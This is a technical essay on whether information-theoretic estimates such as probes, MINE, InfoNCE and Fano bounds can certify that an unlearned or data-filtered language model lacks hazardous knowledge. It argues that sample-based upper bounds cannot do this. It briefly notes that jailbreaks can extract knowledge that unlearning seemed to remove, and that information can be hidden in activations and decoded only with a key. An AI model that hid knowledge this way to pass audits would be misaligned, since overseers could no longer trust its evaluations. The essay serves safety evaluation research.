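# Can estimated information bounds certify that a model lacks hazardous knowledge?

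## What a certificate of missing knowledge would have to show

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, including text on dangerous subjects such as virology, toxic chemistry and attacks on computer systems. To keep that knowledge out of a model, developers mainly either filter the data before training or apply unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer holds the chosen knowledge. Either way, someone has to check the result. Asking the model questions is not enough, because it can fail to answer and still hold the answer. Some researchers therefore look inside the network and use information theory to estimate how much knowledge of the subject it holds.

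A developer might train a small predictor on a model's internal state, or run a neural estimator of mutual information, find that almost nothing about dangerous virology remains, and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge and is safe to release. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, come close to this reasoning when they suggest that their measure of leftover information, as it approaches zero, could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". They also concede that they can offer no certified guarantee and that their estimator gives a lower bound. The true amount of information could be far larger than a lower bound, so a small bound doesn't show that little information remains.

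*Unlearning Imperative* (2025) separates evaluation, which measures how well an unlearning method meets its objectives, from verification, which aims to certify the unlearning with a bounded guarantee. A certificate based on information must state that the amount of hazardous information left in the model is below a specified level, and must give the probability of error and the assumptions.

### Who wants such a statement, and who accepts one

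Demand for such a certificate is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced a study of data filtering, it noted that many governments worry about these models because nobody can recall them after release. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, since a user can fine-tune the refusals away. A lack of knowledge would be harder to undo. The research group EleutherAI, which co-ran the study, notes in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help anyone build one, even if it never refuses.

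Governments might also want such statements about each other's models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider states that evaluate foreign systems to confirm some property of them. They expect secure hardware to make it possible to prove that the inspected model is the deployed one. They are less hopeful about the evaluations themselves, and warn that many important properties may remain impossible to confirm because the science is young.

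No developer or government appears to accept an information estimate for these purposes today. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, when deciding whether to release its gpt-oss models in 2025, the company fine-tuned them for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with other models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that company based the release of its Inkling models on internal evaluations, red-teaming by four outside organisations, and variants fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release would probably add no material risk beyond that of open models already in circulation, which is a much weaker claim than that the models lack hazardous knowledge. The company treats the removal of dangerous knowledge as an open research question.

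In actual release decisions, the closest thing to a claim that a model lacks knowledge rests on data filtering. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. The institute tested filtering in protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Its advice on open-weight systems favours audits with full access to the model and worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers also worry that some people already rely too heavily on unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) addresses "practitioners and policymakers relying on unlearning for safety certification" and warns them that existing methods fail once someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a routine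 step for running it on cheaper hardware.

### Entropy, mutual information and the instruments

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they change with every prompt. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a fact or label from the activations. A critic is the part of a neural estimator of mutual information that learns to distinguish true pairs (an activation with its own label) from shuffled ones (an activation with another input's label). If the critic can tell them apart, activation and label depend on each other.

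Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a four-option question with equally likely answers has 2. Mutual information is the uncertainty about $Y$ that disappears when one observes another quantity $Z$:

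$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z).$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Processing $Z$ further cannot increase it, a rule called the data processing inequality.

### Three quantities under one name

"The information a model holds about virology" can mean the information in the weights about a fact, the information in the activations about a label, or the information a limited reader can use. A low value for one does not imply a low value for the others.

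Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights, so the information in the weights matters most for a release. It is also the hardest to define. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Because that year is fixed, it has zero entropy, and any model's weights have zero mutual information with it, even if the model can output the date. Getting a meaningful number requires supposing that the fact could have been different. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, imagine a world in which the right answer was 1949, and count the fact as removed when the weights have zero mutual information with the answer. The randomness then comes from which world supplied the training text.

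Nobody can train a large model many times over in both worlds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that there is only one dataset and one trained model, and that entropy cannot be measured from a single sample. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) face the same problem in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* The weights no longer vary after training, so the analyst has to supply any distribution over them. Their measure needs one distribution chosen before seeing the data and another chosen afterwards, and they compare this choice to choosing a unit of measurement. The measure is useful for explaining why networks generalise, which was its purpose, but its dependence on the analyst's choices makes it awkward to use in a safety threshold.

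Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. They define a model as having memorised a text to the extent that the text has a shorter description with the model than without it. This definition needs no distribution over worlds, but no algorithm can find the shortest description in general, so its length has to be estimated with a compressor, which may miss a shorter description. They measure capacity on random strings, whose description length without the model is known in advance. On these strings, missing a shorter description makes the model appear to have memorised less than it has.

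There is an upper bound on the total information in a model's weights, but it is far too loose to show that a specific piece of knowledge is missing. Morris and colleagues show that what a model memorises about its training set cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model, and their experiments put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold roughly 29 billion bits, while a page of English compresses to a few thousand bits. Even showing that a model holds no information about some fact would not settle what the model can do, since, as Thinking Machines cautions, a capable model might re-derive what a filter removed.

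The information that activations carry about a label is easier to define. The analyst draws passages from a collection, each labeled by whether it belonged to the deleted material, then runs the model on them and records the activations. Because labels and activations both vary across passages, the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ between them is well defined, but its value may change if the analyst uses a different collection.

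Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that a network's activations hold no more information about a label than the input sentence does, and exactly as much if no two sentences produce identical activations. An untrained network with random weights would normally meet that condition. The label "this passage is about virology" depends only on the passage, so under that condition the activations of an ignorant model and an expert one both carry the label's full entropy, because a reader with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the passage from either and consult a textbook. The mutual information between activations and label therefore reflects how well the activations preserve the input. It measures the model's knowledge only if the input does not already determine the label.

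Measuring activations can also underestimate what a model knows. The network computes its activations from the weights and the prompt, so for a fact the prompt does not reveal, they cannot carry more information than the weights do, but they can carry much less. Deeb and Roger point to RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which perturbs a model's activations on harmful prompts and is meant to preserve them on harmless ones. Probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, but jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still extract the information.

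Researchers who find the unlimited reader too abstract ask how much a limited one can extract, which is called usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) treats mutual information as the theoretical limit on extraction and proposes a measure that also restricts how much data the reader has to learn from. The data processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure, nor should it, because deciphering a coded letter adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the letter much more informative to the person holding it. A low value shows only that readers in the chosen class can extract little.

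### What a probe's loss can bound

Suppose a probe looks at an activation $z$ and assigns a probability $q(y\mid z)$ to each possible label. Its penalty in each case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, and the average penalty over fresh cases is its cross-entropy, $L(q)$. Pimentel and colleagues split that average into two parts:

$$L(q) = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big].$$

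The first part is uncertainty that no reader could remove. The second is the probe's own error, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's version of them. A divergence of this kind is never negative, so $L(q)$ is at least $H(Y\mid Z)$. Subtracting both from the label entropy gives

$$H(Y) - L(q) \;\le\; I(Y;Z).$$

Label entropy minus the probe's expected loss is therefore a lower bound on the information, and it falls short by exactly the probe's error. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best probe available, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers had previously preferred simple probes, on the theory that a complex one might learn the task by itself.

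A balanced yes/no label has an entropy of 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.92 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.08 bits of information about the label. A probe that always assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of 1 bit and gives a lower bound of zero. An overconfident probe can have a higher loss, such as 1.3 bits. This gives a lower bound of −0.3 bits, which is true but useless because mutual information is never negative.

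The loss has to be measured on held-out cases. A large probe can memorise its training examples, and its loss on those may be so low that the supposed lower bound exceeds the true information. The average loss over a finite number of held-out cases also varies by chance, so a claim that the information is present needs a margin of error.

More test data cannot turn the chance-level result into an upper bound on the information. Suppose two units in the network each take the values 0 and 1 at random, and the label is 1 whenever they differ. A linear probe on both units can do no better than fifty-fifty, so its lower bound is zero however many examples it is given. The true information is 1 bit, the maximum, and a probe with a single hidden layer recovers the label without error. If the activations instead held the label encrypted under a good cipher with a fixed key, no probe of practical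 size would recover it, but the information would still be 1 bit. The gap between the bound and the true information is the probe's own error, which can't be calculated without already knowing the true probabilities $p(y\mid z)$.

A critic faces the same difficulty, in that its failure to find dependence may be a fact about the critic.

### What a true upper bound would buy

Suppose someone had proved that a model carries at most 0.08 bits about a hazardous fact with two equally likely answers. The figure comes from Goel and colleagues, who report it for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after RMU, against 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the deleted data. Using it as an upper bound here assumes more than they showed, because their number is a lower bound and their label records whether a sample belonged to the deleted set rather than the answer to a hazardous question.

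The tool for turning bits into error rates is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the usual form. If there are $M$ equally likely answers, any reader's error probability $P_e$ satisfies, in bits,

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

For $M = 2$ the right-hand side is $-I$, which is never positive, so every error rate satisfies the inequality. Scarlett and Cevher call the form meaningless in this case. Goel and colleagues nonetheless print a version of it for their two-valued label, where the right-hand side is also never positive and the bound places no limit on any probe.

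The form to use for two balanced answers is

$$I \ge 1 - H_2(P_e), \qquad H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If $I$ is at most 0.08, $H_2(P_e)$ must be at least 0.92, so the error rate is at least 33.5%. A reader can therefore be right at most about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a four-option question, the fuller form of the inequality allows an accuracy of at most about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

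By the data processing inequality, this upper bound applies to anyone who works from the bounded quantity alone, whatever their computing power or method, including methods not yet invented. An upper bound is worth seeking because no number of failed probes can provide this guarantee.

The ceiling is also reachable. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the inequality as an exact maximum, and a model that stores the right answer, flipped at random 33.5% of the time, attains it. That model holds only 0.08 bits, but a reader can use them to answer correctly 66.5% of the time. For small amounts of information, the advantage over guessing grows with the square root of the number of bits, so halving the advantage requires a fourfold cut in bits. To hold a reader to 51% accuracy, the bound would have to be about 0.0003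 bits.

It also matters what the bound covers. Suppose it covers the activations on one prompt, and an attacker rephrases the question eleven times. If each version gives an independent reading that is right 66.5% of the time, a majority vote is right nearly 88% of the time. This is consistent with Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher show that when the readings are independent given the answer, their combined information can be as large as the sum of the information in each, here 0.88 bits. A bound on the weights would cover every prompt.

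### Averages and single facts

Audits usually report an average over a test set rather than a number for each fact, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose the test set covers a hundred independent yes/no facts. One model holds 0.08 bits about each fact, and a good reader gets 66% of them right. Another model holds eight facts perfectly, at 1 bit each, and nothing about the other ninety-two. Its average is also 0.08 bits, but the best possible score is only 54%, from eight certain answers and correct guesses on half of the rest.

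| Average information per fact | Best accuracy if spread evenly | Share of facts known outright if concentrated | Best accuracy if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 89% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.08 bits | 66% | 8% | 54% |
| 0.01 bits | 56% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 bits | 52% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The concentrated model looks safer on a test but may be far more dangerous. If the eight facts it holds settle the eight yes/no choices that a protocol depends on, it supplies the whole protocol. The model with faint traces would get all eight right about 4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for blind guessing.

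Security researchers met this problem well before anyone tried to make a language model forget. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. In an 80-bit version, the secret is a random string of 80 bits. One leak discloses the entire string when it is divisible by 8, and almost nothing otherwise. Another leak always discloses the first 11 bits. The mutual information is about 10.2 bits for the first leak and 11 bits for the second, so by that measure the second is slightly worse. But an attacker can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight with the first leak, and only one time in $2^{69}$ with the second.

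Issa and colleagues propose a stricter measure, maximal leakage. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing the secret, or any function of it, and is never smaller than the mutual information. But it still averages over outcomes. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) objects that maximal leakage stays small as long as highly revealing outcomes are rare, which may not be good enough in privacy-critical settings such as healthcare. The objection seems at least as strong for a protocol that someone needs to extract only once.

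A requirement that doesn't rely on averages is easy to state. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines an ideally unlearned model as one where, for any query and any item on the forbidden list, the probability of a response that reveals the item stays below a small tolerance. This deals with the eight-facts problem, at least for the model's outputs. But the requirement must hold for every possible query, which no finite test can establish by trying queries one at a time.

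Even a bound for every fact would have to state what else the attacker has. Suppose the weights store only whether the answer to a yes/no question matches a random bit. The weights alone carry no information about the answer, but anyone who finds the random bit elsewhere can work the answer out. Issa and colleagues define a conditional form of their measure for an attacker with such side information. For virology, the side information includes the published literature and any data an attacker can collect for further training, so a bound that supports release has to hold for an attacker who already has both.

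## The MINE estimator and the limits on what samples can prove

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues introduced MINE, the best-known estimator that relies on a critic, in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018). *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) applies it to the internal representations of language models, and *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses it in robot learning. An auditor who runs MINE on a model's activations gets a number in nats. What the auditor can prove with it depends on the formula behind it and the number of samples.

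### How MINE trains its critic

The mutual information between a label $Y$ and an activation $Z$ equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $P$ is the distribution of true pairs and $Q$ the distribution of shuffled pairs. MINE uses a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_T \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big] \Big\}.$$

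The function $T$ assigns a score to every pair, and the supremum is over all such functions for which both averages are finite. The expression in braces increases when true pairs score higher and decreases when shuffled pairs score higher.

No choice of $T$ can make the expression exceed the true divergence. To prove this, Belghazi and colleagues use $T$ to build a new distribution $G$, multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by $e^T$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The true divergence exceeds the value of the expression by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,G)$, which is never negative. This gap is zero only when $G$ matches $P$, which happens when $T$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among true pairs to its probability among shuffled pairs, plus any constant. As with a probe, the size of the gap depends on a distribution the auditor doesn't know.

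Suppose the activation reveals a balanced yes/no label perfectly, so the mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance. A critic that scores matching pairs 1 and mismatched pairs 0 gives an estimate of $1 - \ln\frac{e+1}{2}$, or 0.38 nats. Raising the score for a match to 3 gives 0.64 nats, and the estimate approaches 0.69 as the score grows. A critic that gives every pair the same score produces an estimate of zero, however much information the activation carries about the label.

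In MINE the critic is a neural network. At each training step the program takes a batch of true pairs, makes false pairs by shuffling within the batch, computes the expression from the two batch averages, and adjusts the critic's weights to increase it. Taking the logarithm of a small batch's average biases these adjustments, so Belghazi and colleagues smooth part of the calculation with a moving average over recent batches. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, the critic had a linear layer of 64 units for each input. After 50 passes through the data the estimates "appeared to have converged", but a plateau like this shows only that one critic has stopped improving.

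### The claim that polynomially many samples suffice

Belghazi and colleagues offered two guarantees. One is consistency: for any desired accuracy there is some critic architecture, and some number of samples, beyond which the estimate stays that close to the true information. This is little help to an auditor with a fixed dataset, who learns neither the architecture nor the number. The other guarantee gives a number. If the critic has $d$ weights, its scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, the size of its weights is at most $K$, and $L$ limits how fast the scores change with the weights, then an estimate within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ supposedly needs only

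$$n \ge \frac{2S^2\big(d\ln(16KL\sqrt d/\varepsilon) + 2dS + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, which is polynomial in $S$, $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Even a correct version would not give an upper bound on the information. It compares the estimate with the best value the chosen critic architecture could reach, and Belghazi and colleagues simply assume that this value is close to the truth.

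McAllester and Stratos (2020) pointed out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the proof also contains an error. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity can stray by chance, to show that the sample averages of both $T$ and $e^T$ are near their true averages. The number of samples required grows with the square of the quantity's range, but the proof uses the range of $T$ for $e^T$ as well. With scores between −10 and 10, the squared range of $T$ is 400, while that of $e^T$ is about 485 million. The number of samples actually needed therefore grows exponentially with $S$. Keeping $S$ small doesn't solve this when the information is large, because a critic with scores between $-S$ and $S$ cannot produce an estimate above $2S$ nats.

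The August 2021 revision of the MINE paper still contains the faulty step, although two of its authors, Sherjil Ozair and Yoshua Bengio, had already accepted the limit in a 2019 paper. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) cites McAllester and Stratos and concludes that a tight lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

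The estimate can be much too high when a sample misses rare shuffled pairs with high scores, because those pairs can dominate the average of $e^T$. If a million sampled true pairs all score 30 and a million sampled shuffled pairs all score 0, the estimate is 30 nats. But if one in a million shuffled pairs in the full distribution also scores 30, a sample of a million misses every such pair about 37% of the time. Those pairs raise the true average of $e^T$ to about 10 million, whose natural logarithm is 16.2. The formula's true value is then 30 − 16.2 = 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million.

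### A ceiling on proofs of large information

McAllester and Stratos went on to show that no cleverer method avoids this. They consider any procedure that turns $N$ samples into a number and satisfies one condition: for every possible distribution of the data, the number is no larger than the true information with probability at least 99%. Such a guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the data. They prove that, for $N \ge 50$ and whatever distribution the data come from, the procedure returns more than

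$$2\ln N + 5 \ \text{nats}$$

at most 4% of the time. For a million samples the ceiling is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. To prove that two variables share 100 nats, an analyst would need roughly $4\times10^{20}$ samples.

Their argument is easiest to follow for the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself. Suppose the analyst knows $P$ exactly and has $N$ samples from $Q$. Mix a little of $P$ into $Q$:

$$\tilde Q = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q + \frac1N P.$$

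A draw from $\tilde Q$ comes from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Every outcome is therefore at least $1/N$ times as likely under $\tilde Q$ as under $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$, however large $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is. The chance that none of $N$ independent draws comes from $P$ is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4 for $N \ge 2$. When that happens, the sample is exactly a sample from $Q$.

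A 99% procedure can return more than $\ln N$ at most 4% of the time on samples from $Q$. If it did so more often, it would also return more than $\ln N$ over 1% of the time on samples from $\tilde Q$. It would be wrong each time, which would break the 99% guarantee. For a million samples, $\ln N$ is 13.8 nats.

McAllester and Stratos concede that this setting is awkward for mutual information, because it assumes an analyst who knows the joint distribution but can sample only from the two separate ones. They instead prove the main theorem through entropy, using the fact that the mutual information between two discrete variables never exceeds the entropy of either. They start with a distribution that has a huge number of possible values, keep the most likely ones, and spread the remaining probability evenly over a limited set of replacements. The altered distribution has on the order of $N^2$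 values, so its entropy is at most $2\ln N$ plus a constant. A sample of size $N$ usually contains no rare value more than once, and in that case the pattern of counts looks the same under both distributions. So a procedure that must return a small number for the altered distribution will usually return one for the original too.

### Why the theorem does not settle the question of absence

The theorem limits how large a lower bound on information samples can prove. A certificate of absence is an upper bound, so it is a mistake to cite the theorem as showing that a low reading cannot certify missing knowledge. The limit also has no effect in a typical audit, because a yes/no label holds at most 0.69 nats and a four-option answer at most 1.39, far below 33.

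An upper bound on the information requires a lower bound on $H(Y\mid Z)$, which amounts to proof that no predictor could reduce the remaining uncertainty below that bound. A predictor's average loss gives a reliable upper bound on entropy, with a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and find it unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible. But their theorem rules out only large lower bounds on entropy, and a one-bit label has little entropy to begin with, so ruling out a certificate for such a label takes a different argument.

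### Two worlds that look alike

Let $Z$ take $M$ equally likely values. In the coin world, $Y$ is a fair coin toss independent of $Z$, so their mutual information is zero. In the function world, a fixed table lists the result of one fair coin toss for each of the $M$ values, and $Y$ is always the table's entry for $Z$. Because $Z$ determines $Y$, their mutual information is 1 bit, or negligibly less if the table is slightly unbalanced.

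An auditor receives $N$ pairs. If all $N$ values of $Z$ differ, the labels are $N$ independent fair coin tosses in both worlds, so the data have the same distribution and no method can tell the worlds apart, whatever its computing power. The data can help distinguish them only when a value of $Z$ repeats. A repeated value always has the same label as before in the function world, but only half the time in the coin world.

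There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and any two coincide with probability $1/M$, so the chance of a repeat is at most $N(N-1)/2M$. Consider a procedure that sometimes certifies that the information is below half a bit, and whose certificates are false with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the distribution. That guarantee holds for every table that carries half a bit or more, which for large $M$ is practically all of them, so it holds on average over random tables. The procedure's behaviour in the two worlds can differ by no more than the chance of a repeat. Hence, up to a negligible term for very lopsided tables,

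$$\Pr(\text{certificate}\mid\text{coin world}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{N(N-1)}{2M}.$$

If $N$ is one million and $M$ is $2^{64}$, about $1.8\times10^{19}$, the chance of any repeat is about one in 37 million. A procedure that issues false certificates at most 1% of the time can then issue true ones at most 1.000003% of the time, even though the information in the coin world is exactly zero. An auditor who ignored the data and issued certificates at random 1% of the time would do about as well. The same calculation applies to any threshold noticeably below 1 bit, not just half a bit.

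Repeats become likely once $N$ is around $\sqrt M$, here about 4.3 billion. With 19 billion samples, the auditor can expect ten repeats. In the function world the labels agree in all ten, while in the coin world that happens about once in a thousand trials. But $2^{64}$ is a modest number of values. Four 16-bit numbers already have that many combinations, and a single layer of a large language model outputs thousands of numbers for each word or word fragment it reads.

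For some labels, real models resemble the case where the label is a function of the activations. Pimentel and colleagues' result implies that the activations of an ignorant model and an expert one both normally determine whether a passage is about virology, so a certificate of low information would be false for both.

### Published versions of the argument

The closest published result is a lemma by Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*. They compare fair, independent labels with labels whose probabilities are shifted from 1/2 by $\varepsilon$, in a direction chosen at random for each value of the features. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1/2 gives exactly the random table, and their bound on the difference between the two kinds of sample becomes $N/(2\sqrt M)$, or about 0.0001 in the example above. This bound is cruder than counting coincidences but puts the threshold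 in the same place.

Lee and Barber use the lemma for confidence intervals on the average label given the features, so applying it to a certificate in bits goes beyond their result. They find that, even when the distribution of the features is known in advance, such intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of feature values, meaning the fewest values that cover most of the probability, is small compared with the square of the sample size.

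Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, had already treated the extreme case of continuous features, where no value recurs. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip at every point. By Barber's bound, a distribution-free 95% interval for the label's probability then has an average length of at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, however large the sample.

Computer scientists reached similar thresholds by another route. In the coin world the pair $(Z,Y)$ is uniform over $2M$ combinations, and in the function world it is uniform over a random half of them, so telling the two worlds apart is a case of testing whether a distribution is uniform. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) credits Paninski with showing that, for $n$ possible values, this takes on the order of $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ measures the distance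 from uniform. For testing independence, *Quantum Closeness Testing* (2019) traces a series of bounds from 2001 to Diakonikolas and Kane's *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), which settled the question. The hard cases in this literature closely resemble the random table. In *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), a fair coin flip determines whether each combination's probability is slightly raised or lowered.

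The general result is less favourable to the auditor than the two-worlds calculation, which lets the auditor assume that all values of $Z$ are equally likely. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives the optimal number of samples for variables with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ values, where $\ell_1$ is the larger, as the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{\ell_1^{2/3}\,\ell_2^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{\ell_1\ell_2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

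With $2^{64}$ possible activations, a yes/no label and a large $\varepsilon$, the left-hand term dominates, at about 9 trillion. An auditor who wants to know what the activations reveal beyond the prompt has to test for conditional independence, which is harder. If prompt, activation and label each take $n$ values, the test needs on the order of $n^{7/4}$ samples. Leaving constants aside, that is about 180,000 samples for a thousand values each, against about a thousand for plain independence.

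Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) describes many properties of an unknown distribution for which data can support a lower bound but never an upper bound. For example, data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a change too small to detect can always add another. The same limit applies to mutual information when $Z$ has too many possible values for any to repeat in the sample.

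### Few values, smoothness, or a weaker reader

All of these results allow the data to have any distribution. An auditor can avoid these limits by making some assumptions about that distribution.

If $Z$ has few possible values, true upper bounds exist. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) constructs two-sided intervals that assume only a finite number of values. The method bounds how far the observed frequencies can lie from the true ones, then how much the information can change over that distance. In one example, two yes/no variables share 0.105 bits. From 100,000 samples, the better of the paper's two methods gives a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.157 bits, which certifies at that confidence level that the information is below 0.16 bits. The simpler method gives an upper limit of 0.256 bits.

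The number of samples needed rises quickly with the number of values a variable can take. By Stefani and colleagues' formula, about 265,000 samples are enough to estimate the information between two yes/no variables to within 0.1 bits. If one variable has a thousand possible values, the figure is about 190 million. They acknowledge that these numbers are larger than necessary, but activations can take far more than a thousand values.

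Sorting activations into a few bins doesn't solve this, because binning can lose information but never add it. The activations may therefore carry more information than an upper bound computed from the bins, which is why Stefani and colleagues give only the lower end of their interval for binned data. Paninski (2003) proved that the common binned estimators, if misapplied, can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data. An upper bound computed from a few discrete values does work if the attacker sees only those values, such as the letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has the weights.

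Lee and Barber extend this approach somewhat. In their method, the auditor guesses the label's average at every value of $Z$, for instance one half, and checks the guess on the values that recur in the sample. Because values recur by chance, a good fit on them is evidence about the rest, including values that never appeared. At best, the interval's length scales as $M^{1/4}/N^{1/2}$. For $M = 2^{64}$ values, a length of about 0.1 requires roughly 430 billion samples, again ignoring constants.

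When the label depends smoothly on the features, nearby samples can be used in place of repeated ones. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, pair each sample with a nearby one and compare the labels. This estimates the smallest squared error that any predictor could achieve. For a balanced yes/no label, that minimum is 1/4 exactly when the features carry no information about the label. Without assumptions about the distribution, every such estimate converges arbitrarily slowly for some distribution. If the label's average changes at a limited rate as the features change, the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ samples and $d \ge 5$ features.

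At that rate, halving the error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many samples. This is about a thousand times as many for 20 features, and $2^{2048}$ times for a layer of 4,096 numbers. An auditor might argue that the activations vary along far fewer directions, which would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. But the data still cannot establish the smoothness. Barber's bound on interval length holds even when the true relation is perfectly smooth, because the interval must also be valid for relations that are not smooth.

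The remaining option is to claim only that predictors of a stated kind can extract little information. This is the most practical of the three, though the random table may then pass as safe.

### Is information without a key dangerous?

One could object that the random table should pass as safe, because no one could exploit the leak that the impossibility result concerns. A table for $2^{64}$ values would fill about 2.3 exabytes, and nobody can read the label from the activation without it. An attacker with a million samples knows a million entries but will almost certainly never see any of them again.

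The objection is sound for a truly random table, but the argument also works with an encrypted label, which looks just as random to any practical test. Its key can be as short as 128 bits, and whoever holds the key, possibly the person who trained the model, can read the label from every activation. The key can also be simpler. Suppose the label records whether an odd number of 20 particular units, out of 4,096, are switched on, and the units switch on and off independently, half the time each. Any 19 of them reveal nothing about the label. The list of all 20 takes only about 179 bits to write down, and an attacker who obtained or guessed it would read the label perfectly.

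An attacker who has downloaded the model also has more information than the auditor in the two-worlds argument, who sees only pairs of activations and labels. The later layers of the network compute its answers from these same activations, so if the model uses the hidden information at all, the weights already contain a decoder. An auditor with the weights could search for it, but failing to find one would again not prove that none exists.

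So the objection doesn't make the certificate valid. An auditor who relies on it is claiming only that nobody who matters has the key, not that the information is absent. Samples can't support that claim either, because they look the same whether or not a key exists.

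## Which way neural estimators err

An auditor cannot get a distribution-free upper bound from samples of high-dimensional activations, but an estimate might still provide weaker reassurance. A low estimate is some evidence that little information remains if the estimator is known to err upward, but an estimator that tends to err downward can be expected to give low values whether or not the information is there. The direction of error matters especially when the estimator's neural network is too weak to estimate the information accurately.

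### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE in 2018, and at least one index of what remains after unlearning is built on it. Like MINE, it trains a critic $T$ to score pairs. The critic sees a batch of $K$ activations and their $K$ labels, and has to match each activation $z_i$ to its own label $y_i$:

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \ln\frac{e^{T(z_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{T(z_i,y_j)}}\right] \le I(Y;Z).$$

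In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) were the first to prove that this is a lower bound. The bound holds for any critic, but if a critic gives every pair the same score, each fraction equals 1 and the estimate is zero.

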